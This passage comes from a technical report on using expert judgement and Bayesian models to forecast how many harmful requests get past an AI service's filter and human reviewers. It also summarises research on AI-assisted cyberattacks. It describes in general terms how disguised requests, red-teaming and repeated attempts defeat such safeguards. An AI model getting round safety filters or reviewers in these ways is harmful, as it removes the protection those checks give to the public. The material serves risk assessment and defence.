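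If the conditional question is too hard, the expert can work through the causes. Werner and colleagues describe a method for doing this that was designed for extreme insurance losses. Experts list the causes of the first bad event, judge how likely each cause is once the event has happened, and then judge how likely the second event is given each cause. In our example, disguised requests make up 80% of the filter's misses, and the reviewers miss 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The reviewers' miss rate for requests the filter has missed is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The method's developers reported that the actuaries who used it found it easy.

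Analysts of human error often ask for a word instead. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann introduced in 1983, converts a verbal level of dependence into a number K and calculates

P(second failure, given the first) = (1 + K × P(second failure))/(K + 1)

For reviewers who miss 20% of all harmful requests, this gives:

| Dependence | K | Reviewers' miss rate after the filter | Harms a year |
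|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinite | 20% | 10 |
| Low | 19 | 24% | 12 |
| Medium | 6 | 31% | 16 |
| High | 1 | 60% | 30 |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 50 |

If two experts agree about the controls but one rates their dependence "medium" and the other "high", their forecasts would differ by almost a factor of two. The formula's estimates are also somewhat cautious, because even with "low" dependence the conditional failure rate never falls below 5%, however good the second control is.

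Reliability engineers usually ask for a shared-cause fraction, the beta factor. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define it as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common cause failure, in which several components fail from the same root cause within a specified time. If two identical components each fail with probability q, then

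probability that both fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses, a beta factor of 10% means that both fail together about once in 10,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

The same idea works for the filter and the reviewers, even though they aren't identical. Suppose 40% of the filter's misses, or 20 a year, have a cause that always defeats the reviewers too, and the reviewers miss one in six of all other harmful requests. The reviewers then miss those 20 and 5 of the filter's other 30 misses, which again makes 25 harms a year.

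The international standard IEC 61508 sets the beta factor with a checklist. The analyst answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against shared failures and adds up the scores, as Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. The checklist makes the calculation easy to repeat, but the scores come from engineering judgement.

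Records of actual failures suggest that earlier judgements were too optimistic. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, while the industry's data handbook gave 5% to 7%. Earlier figures had generally come from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, so the discrepancy may partly reflect differences between industries. For certain equipment, some installations had no shared failures and others had a great many. An AI service may do worse than any of these installations because attackers, unlike physical causes such as corrosion, deliberately look for whatever defeats both controls.

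### Asking about linked beliefs

The earlier question about a filter's miss rates in different languages used an imaginary result, as Hosack recommends. The same method works for two controls, and the expert's answer gives a correlation.

The expert first gives a range for each control separately. Suppose the quartiles are 5% and 14% for the filter, with a median of 9%, and 14% and 25% for the reviewers, with a median of 19%. The facilitator then asks:

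> Suppose a very large test showed that the filter misses 14% of harmful requests. What would your median for the reviewers be now?

The imaginary result moved the filter from its median to its upper quartile. The correlation is therefore how far the expert moves the reviewers' median towards their upper quartile, as a fraction of the full distance on the log-odds scale. If the expert stays at 19%, the correlation is zero. An answer of 22% is about halfway, so the correlation is about 0.5. An answer above 25% would imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible, so the facilitator would ask the expert to reconsider.

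The expert revises only the median, because revising a whole range is harder. Hosack advises choosing an imaginary result that won't surprise the expert, such as one end of the range already given. With more controls, the facilitator adds imaginary results one at a time and never asks the expert to forget an earlier one. Ten controls would need 45 revised medians, or nine if the facilitator stops after the first imaginary result and assumes the controls have no remaining links.

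Stopping early can lose information. In Hosack's case study, an expert judged how much seagrass would cover an Australian bay under different water conditions. Leaving out all the links changed the prior substantially, by a conventional scale of evidence. The comparison measured how much the expert's answers about the links contributed, but didn't check those answers against seagrass data.

Another option is to have the expert compare two AI services picked at random. If one has the worse filter, how likely is it to also have the worse reviewers? An answer of one half means no link, and two thirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 if the miss rates, suitably transformed, follow bell curves. This works only if the expert knows a range of such services.

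### How well people answer

Most of the evidence comes from small experiments on familiar subjects. Werner and colleagues describe one by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, in which MBA students used six methods to judge relationships such as those between height and weight or between share prices. Asking directly for a correlation gave accurate answers that were rarely mathematically impossible, and a seven-point verbal scale also did well. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the methods most likely to produce impossible combinations. Asking for the probability that two things are both true was the least accurate method. People tend to overestimate such probabilities, so analysts should avoid asking experts directly how often a request gets past both controls.

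The weak result for conditional probabilities may not apply to our question about the reviewers. The students had to judge how likely one quantity was to be above its median if another was above its own median, which is more abstract than counting missed requests. Werner and colleagues suggest that asking for frequencies could make such judgements easier, as it does for single quantities.

The evidence for asking experts about imaginary results is more encouraging. In an experiment by Revie and colleagues, people judged pairs of quantities, such as the life expectancies of men and women in the same country. They were most accurate when told the value of one quantity and asked what they now expected the other to be. They were less accurate when asked how much their uncertainty would shrink, and those answers often implied no correlation or a negative one when the data showed a positive one.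 This supports Hosack's decision to ask only for new medians. Results were less clear in a study of 14 experts on air pollution, where the three most accurate experts had given correlations directly but conditional questions produced more accurate answers on average.

None of these experiments involved safety controls, and people who can judge how height relates to weight may not be able to judge what gets past both a filter and a tired reviewer. If the experts can't answer any of these questions with confidence, the analyst can show the forecast at several levels of dependence. In the example, the forecast rises from 12 harms a year at "low" dependence to 30 at "high" dependence, which is over the company's limit of 15.

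## Putting the judgements into the model and updating them

The filter's prior is Beta(2, 18). Suppose a panel assessing the reviewers considered only requests that had already passed the filter and settled on Beta(5, 20), with a mean of 20% and quartiles of about 14% and 25%. Multiplying the two means by 500 requests gives the usual forecast of 10 harms a year. A company with a limit of 15 also needs to know the probability that the true average exceeds 15, which can't be calculated from the two means alone.

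### Sending distributions through an event tree

Monte Carlo simulation runs the event tree thousands of times, each time with miss probabilities drawn at random from the experts' distributions:

1. Draw a miss probability for the filter from Beta(2, 18), say 0.06.
2. Draw a miss probability for the reviewers from Beta(5, 20), say 0.25.
3. Work through the tree with these values: 500 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 7.5 harms a year.
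4. Store the result and go back to step 1, until there are 10,000 results.
5. Sort the results. Their average is the mean forecast, the 500th smallest is the 5% quantile, and the share above 15 is the probability of exceeding the limit.

Here the mean is 10 and the median is about 8. About 20% of the results are above 15, and 90% lie between 1.5 and 26. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error in the mean is typically only about 0.1. More draws would reduce that error, but not the uncertainty in the experts' judgements.

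Step 2 treats the expert's two beliefs as independent. If they are linked, the analyst draws the reviewers' value from a distribution that depends on the filter's value. A correlation of 0.5 raises the mean to about 11.

The results describe the long-run average number of harms per year. To forecast next year's count, the analyst also draws a random number of harms around the average from step 3. The spread of the forecast then reflects both lack of knowledge and chance. To separate the two, the analyst can simulate many years for each pair of miss probabilities and compare the spread within pairs with the spread between them.

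### Bayesian networks and their appetite for questions

An event tree becomes unwieldy if one circumstance affects several controls, because the analyst has to repeat it on every branch. A Bayesian network represents it once. Each event or condition is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the probability of the second. In the earlier example of requests disguised as fiction, a "disguised" node would have arrows to both the filter and the reviewers. The share of harmful requests that gets past both is then

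0.2 × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.05

or 25 harms a year. The network also works backwards. If a request has done harm, the probability that it was disguised is 24/25, or 96%. Monte Carlo simulation works as before, starting from the nodes with no incoming arrows and following the arrows from there.

Filling in the model is difficult because each node needs a table with a row for every combination of the conditions that affect it. If the reviewers' miss rate depends on disguise, language and workload, with two settings each, the table has eight rows. With ten such conditions, it would have 1,024. Even the eight-row table takes 40 numbers with the quartile method.

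In *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to reduce this burden while building a network about tuberculosis in Australia. Experts also had to say which arrows the network should have. Five variables allow 20 possible arrows, but sorting the variables by when they occur can rule many out, since a symptom rarely causes a disease. In one illustration, this cut the number of questions from 20 to 12.

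The modellers can fill in rough numbers themselves, vary each one, and ask the experts only about those that change the result. This can save a lot of work, but it relies on the rough numbers. If the modellers wrongly think workload hardly matters, for example, the experts may never get the chance to correct them.

According to Nicholson and colleagues, greatly reducing the number of questions usually depends on finding a simple pattern in a node's table. With interpolation, for example, the analyst asks experts about a few key rows and calculates the others from their answers. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of requests when disguise, foreign language and heavy workload are all absent, and 80% when all three are present. Spacing the miss rates evenly between these gives 33% for any one difficulty and 57% for any two. But if disguise alone raises the miss rate to 60%, the interpolated 33%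 is little more than half the true rate.

A formula called the noisy-OR uses one number per condition. Suppose disguise alone would defeat the reviewers half the time, heavy workload a fifth of the time and a foreign language a tenth of the time. If the three work independently, the miss rate when all are present is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64%. Experts give three answers instead of eight, but the formula can't represent interactions between conditions, such as a heavy workload tiring reviewers and making disguises harder to spot. It also gives a miss rate of zero when none of the three is present, unless the analyst adds a term for other causes. Murray and colleagues left that term out to keep their formulas for AI-assisted attacks simple.

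Analysts can also ask about fewer, larger steps. An expert may know how often intruders get into a company's network without knowing how often each method works. Murray and colleagues warn that if the analyst splits such a step too finely, experts may imagine different methods for different parts, and their combined answers may not describe any real attack. But an estimate for a single large step doesn't show which control to improve.

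### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The fullest AI example comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

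The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, such as getting into the network and then gaining an administrator's powers. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from figures that predate attackers' widespread use of AI.

The team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model to check whether outside reviewers would notice mistakes in these baselines. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but there was only one reviewer, who had been warned that some values might be false. The team had raised one step's probability from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The false figure may have pulled that estimate upwards.

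#### From benchmark tasks to risk factors

To find out how each factor changes as AI improves, the team then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. For each factor, they chose the more relevant benchmark and asked what the factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the system.

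Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, which matters in phishing, so for such steps the experts had to infer the system's persuasiveness from its technical skill. The benchmarks also become outdated. The best result on Cybench was about 55% when the team ran its simulations. By July 2026 it was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The panel had already given answers for a system that solves the hardest tasks, and those remain usable, but Cybench can hardly measure any further progress.

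#### Fifty estimates from each expert

The human panel judged only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in the two-round IDEA procedure.

This model had ten factors to judge at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers, one for each step of the four-step question, so an expert gave 200 numbers a round, plus written reasons. The team had already left out factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%, since AI could not raise those much. The work could still take an expert up to a month, part-time. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts, which a later section discusses.

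Some answers suggest that the workload was too heavy or the task too hard. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

#### How the simulation combined the experts

For each run, the simulation picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This affects the result if some experts are more pessimistic than others about everything. Suppose one expert thinks our filter misses 4% and the reviewers miss 10%, and another thinks they miss 16% and 30%. Keeping each expert's answers together gives 2 or 24 harms a year, with a mean of 13. Averaging the experts' answers for each control first and then multiplying the averages gives only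 10.

The method draws each of an expert's factors separately, so it doesn't capture links between that expert's beliefs. It also doesn't account for the rise in the number of attackers that Murray and colleagues expect when attacks become more likely to succeed.

#### Results

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, and systems able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks increased it further. The main cause of the increase varied between models. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made attacks more successful or more damaging.

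In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The written reasons included AI tools that mislead their users, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $20,000, with a range from $10,000 to $150,000, which gives a mean of $40,000. If the estimate with AI is most likely $22,000, with a range from $10,000 to $40,000, the mean is $23,000. The most likely damage has risen, but the mean has fallen by almost half because the highest value has dropped from $150,000 to $40,000. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline,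 so part of the apparent reduction probably comes from the shape of their estimates rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The models are more useful for showing experts where they disagree.

#### Where the controls are

Existing defences, such as antivirus software, affect these models only through the baseline chance that each step succeeds. The team did not model new defences because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. It also left out the AI developers' own safeguards, because determined attackers could still get around them. The models therefore can't show how much a filter would reduce risk.

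Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. An analyst couldn't simply use a filter's miss probability for this, since a blocked attacker can try again. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of getting through per request became a 27% chance per person after three attempts.

Anterola and colleagues multiplied the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and lower if the developer restricts access. They estimated that AI with the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were publicly available. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut exposure by about 98.5%, slightly more than our filter and reviewers achieve together. They did not estimate how strong any real controls are. They chose most of the inputs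 themselves and did not run a simulation.

### Finding the judgement that matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on each judgement. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their means. For the filter and the reviewers, using each control's 5% and 95% quantiles, this gives:

| Judgement changed | Values tried | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
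| Filter's miss rate | 1.9% and 22.6% | 2 and 23 |
| Reviewers' miss rate after the filter | 8.6% and 34% | 4 and 17 |
| Whether the controls share failures | No (20%) and yes (50%) | 10 and 25 |

The last row uses the disguised-request case, in which the reviewers miss half of what the filter lets through. An analyst could easily overlook this case because it concerns the model's structure, and varying only the two distributions would not test it.

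Changing one input at a time misses cases where both are high. Another method estimates how much the forecast's variance (the square of its standard deviation) would fall on average if the analyst learned one input exactly. Learning the filter's miss rate would remove 66% of the variance, and learning the reviewers' miss rate would remove 24%. The remaining 10% comes from the two in combination. If the company can test only one control, it should test the filter.

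Murray and colleagues applied a related measure to their nine models. It compares the whole distribution of damage before and after fixing one factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single piece of research would have made the forecasts much more certain.

Sensitivity analysis can also show that a doubtful input doesn't change a conclusion. Anterola and colleagues assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, which is least plausible for common attacks such as phishing. When they assumed instead that AI-assisted defence prevents 75% of the added harm from common attacks, the total added harm fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Preventing all the added harm from common attacks would still leave about $18 billion. Their conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm therefore still holds, but their conclusion about restricted access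 depends on the values they chose.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using such analyses as a partial check on models that nobody can yet compare with real catastrophes. If the output barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. But a model can be stable and still wrong, for example if it leaves out an important route to harm.

### Updating the filter after 40 tests

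Suppose the company tests the filter on 40 harmful requests and it misses 8, instead of the 3 supposed in the first section. Adding the 8 misses and 32 catches to Beta(2, 18) gives Beta(10, 50), with a mean of 10/60 = 0.167. The forecast rises from 10 harms a year to 16.7. If the reviewers miss half of what the filter lets through, the forecast rises from 25 to 41.7.

Both forecasts assume that the reviewers' miss rate stays the same. The analyst should check this assumption by reading the eight requests. If the requests are so blunt that any reviewer would stop them, the extra misses will do less harm than the forecasts suggest.

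The tests move the 5% and 95% quantiles for the filter's miss rate from 2% and 23% to about 10% and 25%. The chance that the yearly average exceeds the company's limit of 15 rises from 20% to about 50%. The tests also change which judgement matters most. Learning the reviewers' miss rate would now remove 62% of the forecast's variance, compared with 33% for the filter's, so the next test should measure the reviewers' miss rate.

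If the expert's beliefs about the two controls are linked, a test of the filter is also evidence about the reviewers. In a simulation, the analyst can account for this by weighting each draw in proportion to q^8 × (1 − q)^32, where q is the filter's miss probability in that draw. Because each draw includes values for both controls, giving more weight to draws that make the test result more likely also updates the estimates for the reviewers.

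For the expert who thought that the filter misses either 4% or 16% and the reviewers miss either 10% or 30%, the filter's eight misses in 40 make 16% about 900 times as probable as 4%. If the expert's beliefs about the two are independent, the forecast rises from 10 to 16. If they are fully linked, the reviewers' figure also moves to 30%, and the forecast rises from 13 to 24.

### When the prior and the tests disagree

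Bayes' rule produces a posterior even if the prior and the data contradict each other, so before updating, the analyst should run a prior predictive check, which shows how surprising the test result would be if the prior were right. The analyst draws a miss probability from Beta(2, 18), simulates 40 tests with it, counts the misses and repeats this many times. Eight or more misses occur in about 14% of the simulations, so the test result is worse than expected but compatible with the prior.

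The check has to use the whole distribution, because comparing the result with the best estimate alone would make it look much more surprising than it is. If the filter's miss rate were exactly the best estimate of 10%, it would miss 8 or more of 40 requests only about 4% of the time.

If the filter misses 16 of the 40, the test results conflict with the prior, which gives 16 or more misses a probability of only about 0.005. The formula still produces a posterior, Beta(18, 42), with a mean of 30% and a forecast of 30 harms a year. This mean is three times what the experts expected but below the 40% miss rate in the tests. The posterior doesn't show this disagreement, so the analyst should look for its cause before using the forecast.

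The tests are the easiest place to start. Someone may have tested the wrong version of the filter or set the wrong threshold. The 40 requests also may not be independent. If 12 of the 16 misses used the same trick, those 12 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12.

If the tests are sound, the analyst rereads the experts' reasons. Perhaps they all assumed that nobody had published a way around the filter, but somebody has. The analyst should then correct the model and ask the experts again. Their new answers will already reflect the 40 tests, so the analyst shouldn't count those tests again.

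If neither check finds a mistake, the best remedy is to run more tests. Until those are done, the analyst should show the company both the combined forecast of 30 harms and the forecast of 40 implied by the tests alone. Both are well over the company's limit of 15. The analyst shouldn't discard the tests because they contradict the experts, or widen the prior afterwards until the conflict disappears.

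Passing the check is only weak evidence that the prior is right. Under Beta(2, 18), 40 tests would produce no misses about 10% of the time, so even the best possible result would not have shown that the experts were too pessimistic.

### When the tests don't resemble real use

The update formula also assumes that the test requests are like those real users send. If they differ in a known way, the analyst can reweight the test results. Suppose 10 of the 40 test requests were in English, with 1 miss, and 30 were in other languages, with 7 misses. The overall miss rate in the tests is 20%. If two thirds of real harmful requests are in English, the reweighted miss rate is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 23% = 14%. If each language group has its own prior, the analyst can update each prior with that group's tests and then average the results using the same weights.

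Reweighting doesn't help if red-teamers wrote all the requests to be as hard as possible. Analysts sometimes discount such tests by counting each as, say, half a test. The 8 misses and 32 catches then become 4 and 16, and the posterior is Beta(6, 34), with a mean of 15%. But if the tests are harder than real requests, they still push the estimated miss rate up, though less than they would at full weight.

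It is better to treat the miss rates in tests and in real use as separate quantities and ask the experts how they are related. For example, if a large test showed that the filter misses 20% of red-teamers' requests, what share of real users' harmful requests would it miss? If the experts answer 10%, the 8 misses in 40 give no reason to raise the forecast. Because so much depends on this answer, it belongs in the sensitivity analysis with the other judgements.

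Tests also go out of date. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally thought analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. For the filter, the change could be a new version, a published way around it or a shift in the languages people use. After such a change, the old posterior is still evidence about the filter, but the analyst has to ask the experts how much of it still applies.

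## Keeping a record that lets others trace a prior

An elicitation record stores what the experts assumed, what evidence they read and why they chose their numbers. When version 5 of the filter replaces version 4, the analyst has to ask the experts how much of the old estimate still applies, and they can't answer well if nobody recorded this for version 4.

An analyst can test a record by giving it to an outsider, such as an auditor, who picks any number the risk model produces. The number is traceable if the outsider can work back from it to the question, the evidence, each expert's answer and the reason for that answer, and can recompute every step in between. *Traceability in Cyber Risk Assessment* (Syauta, 2016), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, also requires links that run forwards, from the inputs to the decisions based on them. If someone finds a mistake in the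 evidence pack, they can follow the forward links to every forecast it affects. Syauta drew up 31 requirements for software that would keep such links, but did not build it.

An outsider can't recompute a step in which people reached agreement through discussion. For instance, no formula produces Beta(2, 18) from the panel's discussion, so the record has to include the panel's reasons for choosing that prior.

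### An entry for the filter

Each quantity in the risk model gets its own entry. In the one below, expert A is the benchmark tester, B is the abuse investigator and C is the red-teamer.

| Field | Entry F1: the filter's miss probability |
|---|---|
| Question | Of 1,000 requests for help with serious harm, as the attached policy defines it, that real users send during 2027, how many would version 4 of the filter pass at its present threshold? |
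| Conditions | Staff run the filter as its designers intended. Two thirds of the requests are in English. Each attempt counts separately. |
| Evidence pack | Version 3, which leaves out the 40-request test that will update the prior |
| Declared interests | A has done paid work for the filter's supplier. B declares none. The company employs C to find ways past the filter. |
| Round 1, best estimates | A 0.02, B 0.10, C 0.40 |
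| Round 1, reasons | A: "It missed 2% of the supplier's standard test requests." B: "About one in ten got past the last version in the cases I investigated." C: "Four in ten of the requests I write to beat it get through." |
| Round 2, best estimates | A 0.08, B 0.10, C 0.12 |
| Reasons for changes | A: "The standard requests are blunt and all in English. Real ones aren't." C: "Most users don't try as hard as I do." |
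| Fitted curve | Beta(2, 18), by least squares from B's quartiles of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14 |
| Pooling rule | The panel agreed that an impartial observer would find this curve reasonable. As a check, the round 2 estimates average 0.100. |
| Place in the model | First fork of the event tree. The second fork uses entry R1, the reviewers' miss rate on requests that the filter has passed. |
| Reviewer | D, who works for another organisation and was not on the panel. Comments attached. |
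| Expiry | End of 2027, or earlier if a listed trigger occurs |

The entry includes the quartiles as well as the curve because another analyst might prefer a different curve, such as the lognormal, which fitted the quartiles about as well. A fitted curve can also hide disagreement. The NRC reports that beta curves may have done this in a few cases in one of its pilot projects, where a curve with several peaks might have better represented competing views of the equipment.

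Analysts may also want to record how well each expert knows the subject. In another of the NRC's pilots, on leaking reactor valves, the experts could skip questions outside their field but answered nearly all of them. Afterwards they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. Neither the project team nor the peer reviewers thought this solved the problem well, but readers can at least use the ratings to see which answers came from people working outside their speciality.

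The round 1 answers matter even though the model doesn't use them. When the three experts first answered, the average of their distributions gave a 35% chance that the filter misses more than a fifth of harmful requests. The agreed distribution, Beta(2, 18), gives only 8%. EFSA recommends that the person running a SHELF session make this comparison privately, because seeing the average could sway the experts. If the agreed distribution is much narrower than the average, there has to be a reason for it in the discussion, as there is here in the experts' reasons for changing their answers.

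### Tracing a forecast of 17.3 harms

Suppose the company had built a first version of the model straight after round 1, by averaging the three best estimates and assuming that the reviewers miss 20% of whatever reaches them. It forecasts that 17.3 harmful requests a year will get past both controls, which is over the company's limit of 15. A manager who wants to know why could use the record as follows:

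1. The model's calculation is 500 × 0.173 × 0.20 = 17.3, and entry F1 is the source of the 0.173.
2. Entry F1 lists three answers, and (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40)/3 = 0.173.
3. Leaving out one expert at a time gives 25.0 harms without A, 21.0 without B and 6.0 without C.
4. Only C's answer keeps the forecast above the limit, so the manager reads C's reason.
5. C was describing requests written to beat the filter, but the question is about requests that real users send.

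The manager now has grounds to ask C again, but not to delete C's answer. If that answer had come from seeing attacks that the others hadn't, rather than from a misunderstanding, the same trace would have led the manager to the panel's most important evidence.

After checking C's reason, the manager should also read the reasons behind the other two answers, even if those answers are convenient. If C's estimate changes to 0.12 and the others stay the same, the forecast is 8 harms a year. But A had also misread the question, in the other direction, and correcting A's estimate to 0.08 raises the forecast to 10. People who check only the answers that push a forecast over the limit will mostly find errors that made it too high.

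The NRC's process includes a similar check. Before finalizing the results, the team applies them to the decision they are meant for, to see how much the outlying views would change it. If one of those views would change the decision, as C's does here, the final report should describe its effect.

### What existing guidance requires

The SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) package includes forms for recording a session. In the version EFSA describes, the first form covers the people, their interests, the evidence and the definitions, and a second form records the judgements about one quantity. The elicitor fills them in on a projected screen, so experts can correct mistakes as they happen. A newer draft form, *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, has separate fields for experts' first and revised answers, which makes it easier to see who changed their mind.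 Version 4 of SHELF also includes a form, with a completed example, for quantities that depend on each other, such as the miss rates of two controls.

*Review of SEE guidelines*, a supplement to a British health-care report, lists what 16 sets of guidelines on structured expert elicitation (SEE) recommend documenting. The guidelines come from fields such as nuclear safety, ecology and insurance, and none was written for health care. They include SHELF and an older NRC document, as well as part of EFSA's guidance. The last column of the table shows how many of the 16 explicitly recommend documenting each item.

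| Item | SHELF forms | EFSA | NRC | Of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, including data that the experts didn't use | 1 |
| Each expert's answers | Yes, under codes | Yes, under codes | Yes, under names | 5 |
| Reasons | Main reasons for disagreement | Each expert's, under codes | Each expert's | 2 |
| List of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with their backgrounds | 2 |
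| When or how to update | No field | Not listed | Yes | 2 |

Seven of the 16 guidelines recommend collecting experts' reasons and eight more imply it, but only two include reasons in their list of what to document. The low counts therefore don't mean that these items are unimportant under the other guidelines. An analyst could follow most of the guidelines, collect good reasons and still leave them out of the final report, where an auditor would need them.

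The two sets of guidelines that recommend documenting how to update a judgement both come from insurance. One of them also recommends recording how decision makers used the experts' judgements. For the filter, that would mean noting that the company approved its launch because the forecast was 10. If the forecast later changes, the company knows to reconsider the approval.

An analyst who writes the record at the end has to rely on memory for the early steps, so the NRC recommends documenting every step as it happens. It also recommends sending experts the compiled results so that they can catch copying errors. Its outside reviewers attend the workshops and comment during the project, while the team can still correct its mistakes.

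Early involvement can make it harder for reviewers to stay independent. The leaking-valve project had no formally assigned reviewer. Instead, an NRC staff member who took part throughout reviewed it, and that person was also an author of the NRC's guidance. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a stricter rule for AI, under which no organisation audits a developer it has provided services to. By that rule, a consultant who helped write the filter questions could not be reviewer D.

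### Names or codes

European and US practice differ on whether to put experts' names beside their answers. In EFSA's workshops, each expert has a card with both a name and a code such as "Expert A", and only the code appears beside their judgements and comments. The NRC recommends giving experts' names and backgrounds, because people who use a judgement want to know where it came from and experts should stand behind their views. It has held this position for decades. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1995), a memo from the secretary of the NRC's governing commission, called willingness to be publicly identified with one's judgements an important criterion for choosing experts.

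Recording experts' names discourages careless answers and lets readers compare an estimate with the interests of the person who gave it, but it can also discourage honest answers. C works for the company, and an estimate of 0.40 would stop a launch that C's managers want. If those managers will see C's name beside the estimate, C may well give a lower one.

On a small panel, codes give people less anonymity than they seem to. EFSA's guidance includes an invented record of a Delphi survey that lists four participants with their employers, along with their coded answers. One participant gives the reason "I have checked our logs and found this extreme value." A reader who knows which of the four keeps such logs can work out who wrote it. In our entry, C's job alone is enough to identify C.

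For a panel of the company's own staff, a reasonable compromise is to publish the list of experts and their interests, show the answers under codes with the job titles removed, and give the outside reviewer the key to the codes. The reviewer can then question C without C's managers learning which answer C gave. C's reason would also need rewording, because it would identify C as a red-teamer. EFSA allows light editing of reasons, as long as the expert can check the changes. Outside experts have less to fear from the company, so the NRC's case for using names is stronger for them.

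### Reasons that come after the number

The trace to C's answer worked because C gave a specific reason. Many reasons are less useful. In EFSA's invented survey, experts explain their medians with phrases such as "I guess" and "As above", and one expert gives no reason for any estimate. EFSA kept the reasons short for the example and says that real surveys should encourage full explanations, but busy experts may well write reasons like these.

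Even a full explanation may not describe how an expert reached the number. An expert can choose 0.10 by instinct and then think of evidence for it when the form requires some. In the ransomware study, the language-model panellists left their starting figure out of their written reasons, and it appeared only in their reasoning logs, which human experts don't produce.

One remedy is to have experts write down the evidence before they give estimates. The NRC first holds a workshop on the data, where nobody may give estimates, and then a workshop where experts make their judgements. For the filter, each expert could list the two or three facts that matter most, with the time of writing, before seeing a box for the number. An expert may already have a number in mind, so this doesn't guarantee that the facts led to it, but it makes it harder to pick facts to suit the number.

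The analyst can also test how much a reason matters by asking the expert what the estimate would be if that reason didn't apply. If C had said in round 1 that the estimate would fall from 0.40 to 0.12 for ordinary users' requests, the analyst would have known that the reason accounted for nearly all of C's difference from B. If C had still said 0.40, the stated reason couldn't have been the real one, and the analyst would have kept asking.

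Experts who change an estimate should also give a reason for the change. "I moved closer to the others" is a legitimate reason and an important one to record, because readers need to know that the panel's agreement may not reflect any new evidence.

### Details that could help an attacker

The recorded reason that is most useful to an auditor may also be the most useful to an attacker. If C writes that the filter passes requests disguised in a particular way and gives three examples, publishing the record would help attackers evade the filter and raise its miss rate.

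Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. General findings would be widely available, and detailed scenarios and numbers would go only to trusted technical bodies. For the filter, the tiers might be:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Public | The question, the structure of the model, the forecast and its range, and a general description of the reasons |
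| Auditor or regulator | All of entry F1, with each expert's answers and reasons |
| A few security staff | The requests that got past the filter |

Some participants thought that a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. Without the numbers, though, the public can't recompute the forecast, so the record passes the traceability test only for the auditor. The public version should therefore mark everything the company has removed and name the person who checked the full text. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

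Legal risk is another reason for secrecy. A company that records an estimate of 0.40 and launches anyway creates evidence that a court could use against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it record vague reasons or none. The workshop's participants suggested safe-harbour rules, which would give some legal protection to organisations that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy for it. Such rules would reduce the legal risk of keeping candid records, but if they also protected companies that ignored their own experts, they would remove one of the reasons for keeping a record.

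### Tracking assumptions

An expert's answer can become outdated without anyone having made a mistake. Jackson and colleagues describe a system for noticing this, which lists the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, along with the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. When news arrives, whoever maintains the model can check which assumptions it affects. For entry F1 the list might begin:

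| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Where a change would show up | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
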